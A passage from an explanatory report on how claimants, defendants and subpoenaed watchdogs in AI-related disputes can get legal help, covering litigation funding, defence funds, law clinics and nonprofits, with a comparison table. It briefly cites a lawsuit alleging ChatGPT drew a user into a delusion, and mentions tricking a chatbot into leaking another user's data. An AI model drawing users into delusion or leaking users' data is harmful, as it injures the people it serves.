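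A funder may also want a say in the settlement. Burford Capital put about $140 million into antitrust claims by the food distributor Sysco, then in 2022 obtained an arbitration order barring Sysco from accepting settlements that Burford thought too low. Sysco later transferred its claims to a Burford affiliate. A novelist who wanted a quick payment would have much less power than Sysco to resist a funder.

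Outside money can also be used against critics. The billionaire investor Peter Thiel, who had his own reasons to want the news site Gawker closed, spent about $10 million on suits against it, including one by the wrestler Hulk Hogan over a sex tape. Gawker didn't know during the trial that Thiel was funding Hogan's case. In 2016 the jury accepted Hogan's privacy claim and awarded him $140 million, and Gawker went bankrupt.

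### Defence funds and free lawyers

The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, launched in 2023, helps people who face legal threats over good-faith security research and can't pay for their own defence. It could help someone who tricked a chatbot into revealing another user's data. A bias tester might not qualify, for the same reason that the Justice Department's policy on security research fits bias testing badly. Google provided seed money for the fund but did not announce the amount. Because Google is also a frontier developer, a researcher it had threatened might reasonably want to know who decides on applications.

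Even a small legal fund could help watchdogs considerably. With $200,000, it could have paid for written objections to all seven of OpenAI's known subpoenas to nonprofits (about $80,500 at the rates used earlier) or for seven motions to quash (about $193,200). The same amount would have run out quickly in a case like X's suit against Media Matters. Such a fund would therefore be most useful to people who receive a subpoena or a threatening letter, and it would need rules on how much it could spend on one full lawsuit.

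A legal defence fund's donors would attract attention. If a competing developer paid for a watchdog's defence, it would seem to confirm the kind of suspicion that led OpenAI to ask nonprofits about their funders. Raising money from many small donors, publishing their names and having an independent board choose the cases would reduce the problem, though some donors would prefer to stay anonymous.

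University law clinics offer free help from students supervised by experienced lawyers. A joint Boston University and MIT clinic advised the MIT researchers who found security flaws in Voatz, a mobile voting app, in 2020. A clinic at Berkeley represented Authors Alliance when it won the Section 1201 exemptions for academic text and film analysis in 2021. This work mostly needs legal knowledge rather than a large staff. A clinic would find it much harder to take dozens of depositions, and its students leave after a term or two.

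Specialist nonprofits can take on larger cases. The Knight First Amendment Institute represented the NYU researchers in their dispute with Facebook. The Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent one man, Allan Brooks, in a Los Angeles case against OpenAI companies and Sam Altman. Their *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT drew Brooks into a delusion. Artists can also ask volunteer-lawyer groups, such as those in New York and Maryland, for help, though they usually need a low income to qualify.

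The main drawback of free legal help is that the providers choose the cases. They have few lawyers and prefer disputes that could set a useful precedent or win public sympathy, so they may all turn away someone with an ordinary contract dispute.

### Which measure helps in which position

Safe harbors, anti-SLAPP laws and fee recovery do more for defendants than most of the measures in this table.

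| Measure | Claimant | Defendant | Subpoenaed outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public enforcement | Helps if officials take up the same harm, but may bring no compensation | Little direct help | Little direct help |
| Private right to sue | Helps people the law covers, especially if it awards legal fees | None, and may expose startups to weak claims | None |
| Collecting society | Strong help for members whose rights it manages | Little | Could answer for its members if it holds the records |
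| Copyright Claims Board | Helps with small copyright claims if the other side stays in | Caps the possible loss in a copyright dispute | None |
| Litigation funding | Helps with large money claims | Rarely available | None |
| Defence funds and free lawyers | Some help, mostly in cases that could set a precedent | Strong help early on, but a long case can exhaust it | Strong help, because an objection is fairly cheap |
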